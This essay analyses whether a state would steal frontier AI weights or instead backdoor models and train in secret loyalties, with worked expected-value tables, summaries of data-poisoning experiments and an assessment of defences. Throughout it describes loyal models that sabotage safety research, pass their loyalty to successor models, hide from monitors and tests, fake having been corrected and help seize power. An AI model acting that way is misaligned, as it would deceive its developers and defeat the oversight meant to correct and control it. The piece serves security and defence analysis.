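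The penalty was much the same in a destructive case. In 2017, Russian military hackers put malware called NotPetya into an update of Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world. The White House blamed Russia eight months later, and the United States imposed sanctions the next month. These two cases suggest that the United States punishes widespread tampering with trusted software even when the purpose is spying, but they don't show that sabotage always brings a much harsher response. Banerjee and Aarne expect a state caught tampering with a model to face diplomatic consequences and perhaps sanctions. A state caught stealing the weights would face roughly the same.

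An insider has more to fear from the courts. Banerjee and Aarne think the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, though prosecutors have to prove the connection. Without that proof, prosecutors would probably use the main American anti-hacking law. Banerjee and Aarne believe no court has decided whether that law covers an employee who corrupts a model using access he was allowed to have. If he copied the weights, prosecutors could at least bring a familiar charge, theft of trade secrets.

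A state comparing the two has to consider both the chance of blame and the likely response. Suppose it puts the chance of blame at 40% for theft and 10% for a backdoor. The backdoor is then safer unless the victim would respond to it more than four times as harshly as to theft. That seems unlikely if the backdoor leaks a few documents, but quite possible if it puts flaws into the software of hospitals and power stations. The state may not fully control which of these the backdoor ends up doing.

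## Would a model secretly loyal to the state be worth more?

With an ordinary backdoor, the state has to choose the trigger and the payload before the developer trains the model. If a crisis comes a year later, those choices may be wrong for it. A human spy is more adaptable. If his ministry starts negotiating a treaty that nobody foresaw when he took the job, he can work out that his handlers would want a copy.

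A model with a secret loyalty would work more like the spy. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses the word "principal" for the actor such a model serves, here a foreign government. Training gives the model a general goal, and the model judges when and how to pursue it.

### Two scales

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two scales for comparing secretly loyal models. Activation breadth is the range of situations that make the model act on its loyalty, from a single trigger chosen by the attacker to any opportunity it finds in what it reads. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one fixed action to anything it predicts would help the attacker.

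The flawed-code example in the table is an ordinary backdoor. The other three are adapted from Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026) and are the kinds that worry him most.

| | Fixed action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Few situations activate it | Writes one kind of flaw when a certain ministry's name appears | Notices that it is working on AI safety research, sabotages the work and tries to make its successor loyal |
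| Many situations activate it | Drops its refusals whenever a task would benefit the principal | Always looks for chances to help the principal, and takes those it expects to get away with |

Broad activation would remove the need to deliver a trigger. It would also help with targets that the state can't foresee. Suppose another government starts a missile programme two years after the state planted the loyalty. The state couldn't have used the programme's name as a trigger, but a capable model might recognise what it was working on and that the state would want to know about it.

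A secretly loyal model could choose its own action, which would help when a planned payload doesn't fit the situation. For example, it could leak a document if it had a route out of the network, or give slightly worse advice if it didn't. The application it runs in would still limit what it could do, as it limits any backdoor.

The model's freedom to choose how it acts has a drawback when it plants flaws in code. If it invents a different flaw for each program, the state has no known pattern to search for, so the model would have to report where the flaws are, and somebody might notice the report. This freedom is therefore most useful for harm that needs no follow-up, such as bad advice to a minister or a small mistake in a weapon's design.

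### What have researchers built?

For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they call the first models with narrow secret loyalties. They further trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to be loyal to a specific politician, whom they don't name. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the model was supposed to encourage the user, even towards political violence. Otherwise it was supposed to behave like a normal assistant.

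The training set had 60,237 invented conversations. In some, the model showed the loyal behaviour. In others it refused, either because the user showed no extreme views or because a different politician would benefit. The researchers then tested the models on conversations written by an AI model that hadn't written any of the training examples.

The first three rows of the table show the main models. The fourth shows a version trained without the refusals. For the last three, the researchers mixed the poisoned conversations into larger amounts of ordinary chat.

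| Model | Loyal behaviour when intended | Misfires without the extreme views | Misfires for another politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 7 billion, no refusals in training | 77.0% | 22.0% | 19% |
| 7 billion, 12.5% poison | 61.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion, 6.25% poison | 64.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
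| 7 billion, 3.125% poison | 55.5% | 0% | 0% |

Diluting the poison with more clean data made little difference, but the amount of poison stayed roughly constant, at about 48,000 exposures. So the last three rows don't show that a few hundred examples would be enough.

A simpler backdoor took far less training. In the same setup, Lamerton and Roger trained the 7-billion-parameter model to declare its love for the politician whenever it was given an odd sentence about a sunset. It did so every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty took the full set of about 60,000 to reach 70%. They attribute the gap to the loyalty being a more complex behaviour.

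Auditors who could only question the models rarely exposed the loyalty, even when they knew which politician it served. Checking the training data looked more promising. An AI monitor read 100 random conversations from each training mixture and rated how worrying they were. In the mixture with 12.5% poisoned data, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. In the mixture with 3.125%, one of three was. These numbers are tiny, but a sample of 100 from the second mixture should contain only about three poisoned conversations, and finding one gives a developer a reason to look for the rest. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker could write subtler data than theirs.

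The models are also far from useful as spies. They respond to only one kind of user, and they responded less reliably when an automated tester improvised its side of the conversation. When the tester knew both the politician and the activating condition, the main models showed the behaviour 40% to 50% of the time. *Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs*, an unreviewed follow-up, reports that more training widened the range of actions in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it covers only that size and one principal. MATS, a research training programme, still lists the possible breadth of a loyalty's activation and actions as a question for its researchers.

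### Does the model already know how to be disloyal?

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter told one of the agenda's authors that a broad loyalty would be much easier to instil than the author assumed. The commenter argued that a frontier model already knows what the Chinese Communist Party is, roughly what it wants, and how a secret supporter would behave. Anyone could write a short prompt telling the model to be that supporter and treat an unexpected mention of bluebells as a signal from its handler. Training would only have to connect a signal to a role the model can already play. The commenter cited an experiment in which researchers taught a model to answer as Adolf Hitler only under a certain condition, by training it on harmless biographical details that didn't include his name.

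The author agreed that the model already has the knowledge. But a state can't rely on a prompt staying in place in another country's model, so it has to use training data to create a lasting disposition. The author also thought that imitating a famous person on cue was much easier than reasoning strategically for a principal in unfamiliar situations, and expected the strategic reasoning to need considerably more data.

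The gap between 900 and 60,000 examples supports the author's view, though it comes from one method and one kind of loyalty. If a model learns loyalty mostly by drawing on what it already knows about the world, larger models should need fewer examples. Lamerton and Roger's results can't properly test this, because they report loyalty only after all three sizes of model had the same full training. The models scored equally, so the larger ones didn't end up more loyal, but they may have learned sooner.

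### Why a state might wait

Banerjee thinks a secret loyalty can do catastrophic harm only if three conditions hold. The attacker must be able to train in the loyalty it intends, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough and in a position to help its principal.

He thinks developers' models already meet the first condition or soon will. Concealment is less certain, because a human spy can think in private, but a developer can read much of a model's written reasoning and prevent the model from communicating privately with other agents. Still, he doubts that monitoring will keep up as models become more capable.

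For the last condition, Banerjee considers superhuman persuasion and control of robots but expects automated AI research to matter first. Once an AI can train its successors, a loyal one could pass its loyalty on to them. The state would need to plant the loyalty only once, and later models would carry it into whatever positions they reached.

Banerjee therefore expects an attacker to wait until AI automates AI research. Another reason he gives is that instilling the loyalty will probably be too hard for one researcher without help from the company's own research AI.

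Tom Davidson describes the dangerous sequence in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). AI takes over nearly all of a company's AI research. A secretly loyal model then tampers with development so that future models share its loyalty, until all the company's superintelligent systems serve the same principal. Those systems then seize power. Davidson thinks data poisoning could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research, whether the loyalty is always active or activated by a password.

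He adds that a password might remove all of a model's safety guardrails, and that an insider could then use the unguarded model to put a loyalty into the next one. This would need only a simple backdoor in the first model, so a state wouldn't have to solve the harder problem of instilling a loyalty until it had a capable AI to help.

The sequence is plausible as a warning, but each step depends on people at the company failing to notice something. Davidson calls his piece a rough research note. It also isn't independent of the other arguments, because he, Banerjee, Lamerton and Roger are among the nine colleagues who wrote the research agenda with Kwon.

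Frontier models already write and review a lot of production code, and developers increasingly use them to build the next generation. To pass on a loyalty, a model would also need other abilities, and *Secretly Loyal AIs* lists some, such as exploiting gaps in logging and review and forging the history of code changes. In January 2026, Davidson still described the catastrophic attacks as a risk from AI much more capable than the models of the time. In May, Banerjee wrote that all three conditions would probably hold within a few years. Whether a loyalty survives depends mostly on how much of the training data and code an AI can change without anybody checking. A company could automate most of its research and still check those changes.

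Waiting also gives defences time to improve, a drawback that Banerjee doesn't discuss much. Davidson thinks it more likely than not that companies will record all their training data in a tamper-proof way by the time these attacks become truly catastrophic, since AI will help them build the system. He is less hopeful if superhuman AI arrives within the next few years. A state might therefore get its people into a company now and leave the model alone until later. Banerjee expects several states to have covert insiders at frontier developers by the time AI research is automated. So a defender who finds an insider today shouldn't be very reassured that the insider has changed nothing.

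### What is inheritance worth?

Axelrod and Iliev's timing model gives a rough idea of how much a state would gain. In the version where payoffs double from 1 to 32, suppose a backdoor has a 30% chance of lasting another year if unused and a 10% chance if used. It is worth about 12 if the state picks the best threshold for using it. If inheritance raises the 30% chance to 95%, the value rises to 20.

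That 95% would be hard to reach. If a company trains three successors a year, the loyalty has to pass to each with a probability of about 98%, assuming the chances are independent.

In this example, acting without getting caught is worth more than inheritance. If the model chooses its actions carefully enough to raise its chance of surviving a year of use from 10% to 90%, the value rises from 20 to about 57. These numbers are illustrative and assume good decisions about when to act. A loyal model makes many of those decisions itself, and the state bears the consequences if the model misjudges how closely people are watching.

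### Getting the right loyalty, and keeping it

A state that tries to train a particular loyalty into a model could end up with a different one. Banerjee imagines an attacker who wants a model to favour Kim Jong Un in discussions of Korea but gets one that supports authoritarian governments in general. Such a model would be easier to notice and might help North Korea's rivals. Banerjee sees little evidence that this will be a serious obstacle, because models given loyalties in experiments have mostly behaved as intended.

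Lamerton and Roger's version without refusals is a reason to be more cautious, because it misfired for other politicians in 19% of tests (perhaps nearer 13%, since the AI judge overcounted). The misfires were mainly for some politicians whose politics resembled the principal's. Adding the refusals fixed the problem, but the researchers knew which mistakes to train against and controlled the whole training set. A state that wants a loyalty to work in situations it can't foresee will struggle to write examples of every possible mistake.

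*How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* makes the more general point that the attacker has to solve a version of the alignment problem, which is getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend. The attacker and the developer can both lose if the attacker hands power to an AI that turns out to have some other hidden goal. The essay also suggests that many attackers might accept a 90% chance of losing control for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence. A secure government seems unlikely to accept those odds, because it would be risking its country, though a desperate one might.

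The loyalty also has to survive later training. Banerjee gives the example of an attacker who acts in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The remaining three months of legitimate training could remove the loyalty, much as the buyer's training weakened the supplier's backdoors. Banerjee concludes that the attacker must also teach the model to resist correction, for instance by pretending to have changed. Acting at the end of training would avoid this problem, but developers keep training their models after release, so the attacker can't be sure which training will be the last.

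If a model that resists correction has learned the wrong loyalty, it may resist the state's attempts to change it as well as the developer's. The state also has less access to the model than the developer does.

Davidson suspects that frontier companies don't yet reliably prevent someone from replacing a widely used model. If so, he says, the easiest way to deploy a loyal model is to train one elsewhere and swap it in. A state with enough access could do this and avoid the later stages of training, but the company's next model would still replace the loyal model unless the loyal model could influence its successor.

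### What would a discovered loyalty reveal?

A secret loyalty, unlike a meaningless trigger, indicates who benefits from the backdoor. If auditors find that a model consistently protects one government's secrets, that government becomes the obvious suspect.

The state could still claim that the loyalty was an accident. In July 2025, people found that xAI's Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, and xAI said this was unintended. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that accidental loyalties, if they are common, make deliberate ones somewhat easier to deny, especially when the principal appears often in the training data. Training might accidentally make a model favor Beijing, but it would be much harder to explain away a loyalty that seems designed to avoid detection, such as one that disappears whenever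 the model is being tested.

### How does the state give orders?

A loyal model would act on its understanding of what the state wants, which may be out of date. Suppose a government plants the loyalty during a hostile period and then begins secret peace talks with the target. The model may keep sabotaging the target's weapons research because nobody has told it about the talks. If the state changes leaders, a model loyal to the old president might treat the new one as an enemy. A model loyal to the office would have to decide who the president is after a disputed election.

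*How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* therefore expects the model to need continuing contact with its principal and a way to check who is speaking. The check could be a password, a question only the principal can answer, or a recognisable feature of the principal's writing. Defenders could exploit any of these by impersonating the principal and watching what the model does.

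Contacting the model also brings back part of the trigger problem, because the state has to get its message to the target's copy, which may run on a network that accepts nothing from outside. The state could avoid the need for contact by training the model to pursue one simple aim that will never change, but most states have few such aims in their foreign policy.

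## In which situations does the backdoor come out ahead?

A state can compare its options by estimating what each is worth on average. The expected value of an operation is

EV = p × V − C − b × L

Here p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the state, C is the cost, b is the chance that the victim blames the state, and L is the penalty that follows. The state pays the cost whether or not the operation works, and the victim can punish the state even for a failed attempt.

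All the inputs below are illustrative. Nobody has measured these chances for a frontier model, and the experiments on single steps are only a rough guide.

### An outsider, an insider and a thief

A backdoor has to get through six steps. Each chance in the table is conditional on success in the earlier steps, so multiplying them gives the chance of getting through all six.

| Step | Outsider who publishes poisoned text | Insider who acts late in training |
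|---|---|---|
| The poison gets into the training data | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The model learns the behaviour | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The behaviour survives the remaining training | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The target uses the model in time | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| The trigger appears in the target's work | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| The payload achieves something | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **All six** | **1.1%** | **7.9%** |

The insider can see the developer's filters and release plans and choose a trigger to suit them. But the insider's backdoor is no more likely to survive than one planted in pretraining, even though less training remains. In the supplier experiment, backdoors added by fine-tuning mostly faded under clean training, while some planted in pretraining held up well.

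If theft of the weights has a 20% chance of success, and we ignore cost and blame, the outsider's backdoor would have to be worth about 18 times as much as the stolen weights to have the same expected value (0.2 ÷ 0.01125). The insider's would have to be worth about 2.5 times as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. If a stolen copy were worth $500 million to a state, the outsider's backdoor would have to be worth about $9 billion and the insider's about $1.3 billion.

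The 20% can't be checked against past cases because, according to the same report, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. If the true chance of stealing the weights is 5%, the insider's backdoor comes out ahead even if it is worth only two thirds as much as the weights, but at 50% it has to be worth more than six times as much. So the answer depends as much on how well developers guard their weights as on how well backdoors work.

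An outsider's odds improve if several developers collect the same poisoned data, because the target is then likely to use one of the affected models. Raising the probability of that step from 0.5 to 1 doubles the total to 2.3%. The state can also insert an obscure trigger into code it has already broken into, which Banerjee finds more concerning than the broad trigger in the 2028 story. If that also raises the probability of the trigger step to 0.9, the total reaches about 4%, and the backdoor has to be worth five times as much as the weights to come out ahead. But a state that can edit the target's code has less need for a backdoor.

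### What blame does to the ranking

Suppose stolen weights are worth 100 to the state and a working backdoor is worth 200. Theft and the insider operation each cost 2, and the outsider's campaign costs 1. The chance of blame is 40% for theft, 20% for the insider and 10% for the outsider. The table gives the expected value of each option, rounded to whole numbers.

| Operation | No penalty | Penalty of 30 for either | Penalty of 30 for theft, 60 for tampering |
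|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Insider's backdoor | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Outsider's backdoor | 1 | −2 | −5 |

Theft is the best option if no attack is punished. If every attack carries the same penalty, the insider's backdoor becomes better than theft once that penalty rises above about 21, because the victim is half as likely to blame the state for the backdoor as for the theft. Doubling the penalty for tampering alone puts theft ahead again.

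In both columns that include a penalty, the outsider's backdoor is worth less than doing nothing, because its chance of blame, though low, is about nine times its chance of success.

A real state would have to guess the penalty. The United States hasn't declared what it would do about theft or sabotage of AI systems, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper says that the US government generally identifies who is behind a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this publicly. The more than 20 leaders and experts it drew on, from industry, government and civil society, ranked a national deterrence strategy as the most important priority in AI security.

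Gekker and colleagues want the US government to settle its responses internally and publish a vaguer version, so that it keeps some freedom to act. The example suggests that theft and tampering should not carry the same penalty. The victim is more likely to trace a theft, so an equal penalty discourages theft more than tampering.

### Six situations

The payoffs and chances also depend on what the state already has and what it wants. The table compares the four options, with the strongest in bold.

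| The state's situation | Steal the weights | Spy on people | Attack an application | Plant a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of hardware but weaker models | **Quickest gain** | Slower, but methods last longer | Little help | Little help |
| Little hardware | Enough for a small private service | Useful | **Uses the victim's hardware** | Uses the victim's hardware, but much harder |
| Wants a known secret | No help | **Direct** | **Direct** | Slow and uncertain |
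| Preparing for war | Helps its own planners | Helps to choose targets | Useful until somebody fixes the flaw | **Strongest case, given inside access** |
| Its companies publish popular models | Worth less if those models are good | **Reaches people who avoid its models** | **Reaches people who avoid its models** | Easy to plant, hard to deny |
| Developer lets little data out but must admit training data | Very hard | **Secrets are small enough to get out** | Reaches customers, not the isolated model | Overtakes theft |

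A state with **plenty of hardware but weaker models** can use a stolen model immediately, though the advantage shrinks as newer models appear. A backdoor might damage a rival's research, and delaying the rival by a month would narrow the gap as much as gaining a month. But a backdoor wouldn't give the state's own engineers a better model to work with.

The backdoor can easily beat theft when the state is short of chips. If the shortage cuts the value of a stolen copy to a quarter, the insider's backdoor has to be worth only about 0.6 times the copy's full value to come out ahead, down from 2.5 times. But it doesn't beat an ordinary attack on an application. That attack also runs on the victim's machines, and the state can repeat it until it works.

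If the state already knows which secret it wants, it should go after that secret directly. If the secret is a training method, the state has many places to look. According to a later RAND report, research insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, which makes them far harder to contain than weights.

A backdoor could be enormously valuable to a state preparing for war. Being blamed for it would also matter less once war began, because a country already at war with the attacker has few sanctions left to impose. States have also tampered with each other's military technology in peacetime. Banerjee gives the example of the CIA's Operation Merlin, which passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran.

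A backdoor meant for war is useful only if the war comes while it still works, whereas stolen weights are useful whether or not there is a war. If the chance of that is one in five, an insider's backdoor has to be worth about 13 times as much as stolen weights in wartime to come out ahead, and an outsider's about 89 times. So a state has a good case for a backdoor only if it has inside access, thinks war is fairly likely and has a target where one failure would matter a great deal, such as an air-defence system.

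**Popular models from the state's own companies.** A government with enough influence over such a company can have the backdoor planted directly, so the first step is nearly certain to succeed. But a hostile defence ministry is unlikely to run the model. If the chance that it does is one in ten, and the other steps have the same probabilities as in the insider case, the operation has a 2.3% chance of success. If the target is a less careful supplier with a three in ten chance of using the model, that rises to 6.8%.

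The main obstacle for this state is therefore getting the right people to use the model. A small customer that already depends on the model would be a much better target than a rival power.

### Does better security against theft invite tampering?

The last row of the table rests on an argument that tampering may become easier than theft, even though states want it less. To stop theft, a developer can put its best model on an isolated network and restrict what leaves. Weights are enormous, while the results researchers need to take out are usually small, so a strict limit on outgoing data is practical. Incoming data is harder to restrict because training requires a great deal of it from outside.

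A state that can't steal the weights might therefore try to poison training data instead, such as the data for a monitor, an AI model that checks another model's work for signs of misbehaviour. Another part of the argument is that a model its developer trusts may be an easier target than one it distrusts, because the trusted model has fewer safeguards.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft published in March 2026, supports both parts of the comparison. It places systems that handle the most sensitive weights in isolated enclaves and uses hardware to cap how fast data can leave them. The cap is meant to make theft impractically slow even if nobody notices the attempt. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that this works against every kind of attacker because nobody can steal more than 10 GB if only 10 GB leaves the data centre.

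For incoming data, the draft requires a separate staging area, automated screening and human review of suspicious material, but it describes the best available screening as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". Although the draft is meant to keep out the most capable states, it sets a firm limit only on outgoing data and leaves the screening of incoming data as an unsolved research problem.

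An upload limit is harder to apply to a model with many customers, because its answers have to be sent out to them. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* predicts that the total output of a developer's most powerful model probably won't exceed the model's size by more than a few orders of magnitude. If the output is 100 times the size of the model, an attacker who can replace 1% of the output with stolen weights gets a complete copy.

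An attacker who controls the machine running the model might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) tests a way to catch this. A separate trusted machine reruns the model on the same inputs, with the same random seed, and checks whether it would plausibly have chosen the same words. Identical runs don't always give identical results, so some differences are innocent, and the attacker can still hide a little data in them.

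In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the check reduced an attacker's capacity to hide data by more than 99.5%. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. They tested only models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, and the check covers only theft through hidden data.

A 200-day delay would destroy most of the value of a stolen model. In the earlier worked example, an unreleased model gave a total advantage of 40.5 to a state whose own model was six months behind the best one on sale. If the state has to wait 200 days for a complete copy, the total falls to about 3. A copy of the best model on sale would be worth nothing to that state by the time it was complete.

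The same delay does little to protect research secrets. One terabyte in 200 days is 5 GB a day, enough for 100,000 documents of 50 kilobytes each. So a state that such limits keep from stealing the weights may try to steal research secrets before it tries to backdoor the model.

The argument is therefore right about the ranking. If controls on outgoing data cut the chance of theft from 20% to 1%, an outsider's backdoor becomes slightly more likely to succeed than theft, but its own chance of success stays at only 1.1%. A state that finds both too difficult can copy the model's abilities through distillation if the developer sells access to the model.

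The network described in the draft standard has no outside connections, so a backdoored model there would be useful for sabotage but not for spying. The same is true in an isolated military system. The model could spoil research or write bad code for its successor, so the argument for a backdoor applies best to a state that wants to slow a rival's AI programme.

A state might also be wary of this kind of sabotage because corrupting the system that keeps a powerful AI under control could leave the AI under nobody's control, which would endanger the attacker too. This may be the main reason states would want tampering less than theft. The danger is less likely to deter an attacker that misjudges what the damage will do.

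Developers haven't yet built the strong defences that the argument assumes. The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft, wants to make this level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029. Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth and requires two people to authorise some actions, but it describes these measures as protection against non-state attackers. Until developers can withstand state attackers, an intruder who reaches the weights will probably find it easier to steal them than to backdoor the model.

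### One intrusion, two uses

A state doesn't always have to choose between the two, because an intruder inside a developer's network may be able to both copy the weights and tamper with the next model. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* names China and Russia as states that may want to steal from AI data centres or sabotage the systems in them. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, by the American think tank FAI, recommends response plans that cover weight theft, manipulated training data and poisoned checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

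Stealing the weights can also make a backdoor more likely to succeed, because the attacker can practise on the developer's real model instead of guessing its behaviour from another model. If practice raises the insider's chance of survival from 60% to 90% and the payload's from 60% to 80%, the whole operation's chance of success doubles to about 16%. The gain will be smaller if the next model differs much from the stolen one.

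The main reason to keep the backdoor and the theft separate is that discovery of one endangers the other. Copying terabytes of data is conspicuous, and a developer that notices will look for whatever else the intruder did. It may then restore an earlier checkpoint and discard recent training data, which would remove the backdoor. If the developer finds the backdoor first, it will hunt for the intruder, and the state loses its chance to steal the next model.

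In the blame example, whether combining theft with a backdoor makes sense depends on the penalty for tampering. Suppose the theft leads to discovery and blame 40% of the time, and the developer then removes the backdoor before it has done anything. The backdoor's expected payoff falls from about 16 to 9.5. With a combined cost of 4 and a penalty of 30, doing both is worth about 14, more than theft alone (6) or the insider's backdoor alone (8). If the penalty is 60, doing both is worth about 2, and the state does better by only stealing the weights.

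A patient state could reduce the overlap by using separate people and stolen accounts for each job. It could also plant the backdoor first and steal the weights only after using the backdoor, although the weights might be out of date by then.

No public case shows a state both stealing an AI developer's weights and backdooring its models. Defenders still have good reason to treat evidence of one attack as a warning of the other. After a theft, a developer that only changes passwords and tightens its limits on outgoing data may still train its next model on poisoned examples.

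### Which protections change the result?

Limits on outgoing data change the ranking most, while insider controls are probably the best protection overall because they make both theft and tampering harder. The table assumes that each protection does the following on its own:

- Limits on outgoing data cut the chance of theft to a tenth.
- Insider controls cut the chance that an insider gets poison into the data from 0.5 to 0.2, and the chance of theft from 20% to 15%.
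- Data provenance, a record of where training data came from and who changed it, cuts the first step from 0.5 to 0.25 for the insider and from 0.3 to 0.2 for the outsider.
- Checking one supplier's model against another's cuts the payload's chance from 0.6 to 0.2 for the insider. For the outsider it falls only from 0.5 to 0.3, because public poison may have reached both suppliers.

| Protection | Theft | Insider's backdoor | Outsider's backdoor | Value an insider's backdoor needs, relative to the weights |
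|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 7.9% | 1.1% | 2.5 times |
| Limits on outgoing data | 2% | 7.9% | 1.1% | 0.25 times |
| Insider controls | 15% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 4.7 times |
| Data provenance | 20% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 5 times |
| Signed weights | 20% | 7.9% | 1.1% | 2.5 times |
| Several suppliers | 20% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 7.6 times |

The sizes of these effects are guesses, but we can be fairly confident about the direction of some of them. Limits on outgoing data make theft harder but don't prevent poisoning, so they push a state towards tampering. Provenance and cross-checking push it towards theft. A developer that invests only in limits on outgoing data should expect any state that still wants to attack it to consider poisoning the training data.

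**Insider controls** include background checks, monitoring and a rule that two people must approve sensitive actions. If one employee in 100 secretly works for a foreign state, the chance that two people picked at random are both agents is about one in 10,000. The rule protects less in practice, because an agent may choose a busy colleague who signs without reading. The SL5 draft leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough to keep out a determined state or need the government's help.

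Banerjee argues that securing the **provenance of the training data** does the most to keep a model free from tampering. He says a developer with a tamper-proof copy of that data could run the whole dataset through the finished model and watch for bad behaviour. The poisoned examples might then reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive, and the developer might need to know what kind of behaviour to look for.

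Provenance is a useful addition to filters, because filters have to be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poison. To get 250 poisoned documents (about 287,000 tokens) past it, an attacker would have to supply 250,000 documents (about 287 million tokens). The filter therefore helps by increasing the attacker's work, but the poison would still be only 0.00029% of a hypothetical 100-trillion-token dataset. This calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough to backdoor a frontier model, which nobody has shown.

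Some poisoned training data may be impossible to spot by reading it. Banerjee and Aarne describe Phantom Transfer, an attack in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Banerjee also describes a related experiment in which a model that preferred owls produced plain sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The preference transferred only when both models came from the same base model. A record of which model or contractor produced each example would help, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the poison.

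**Signed weights** let a developer check that the model on its servers is the one it approved. They change nothing in the table because none of its three attacks replaces finished weights. Signatures may be the best defence available against that kind of swap, and they are cheap. They don't help much during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed copy to compare them with. They also don't reveal a backdoor that the model learned from poisoned data before it was signed.

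**Buying from several suppliers** is a protection customers can arrange themselves, but it works only if they use one model to check another's answers. If three models each have an independent 5% chance of containing a backdoor, a ministry that buys all three has a 14% chance of getting at least one backdoored model, compared with 5% if it buys only one. Giving each department a different model without comparing their answers therefore makes it more likely that some department is using a backdoored one.
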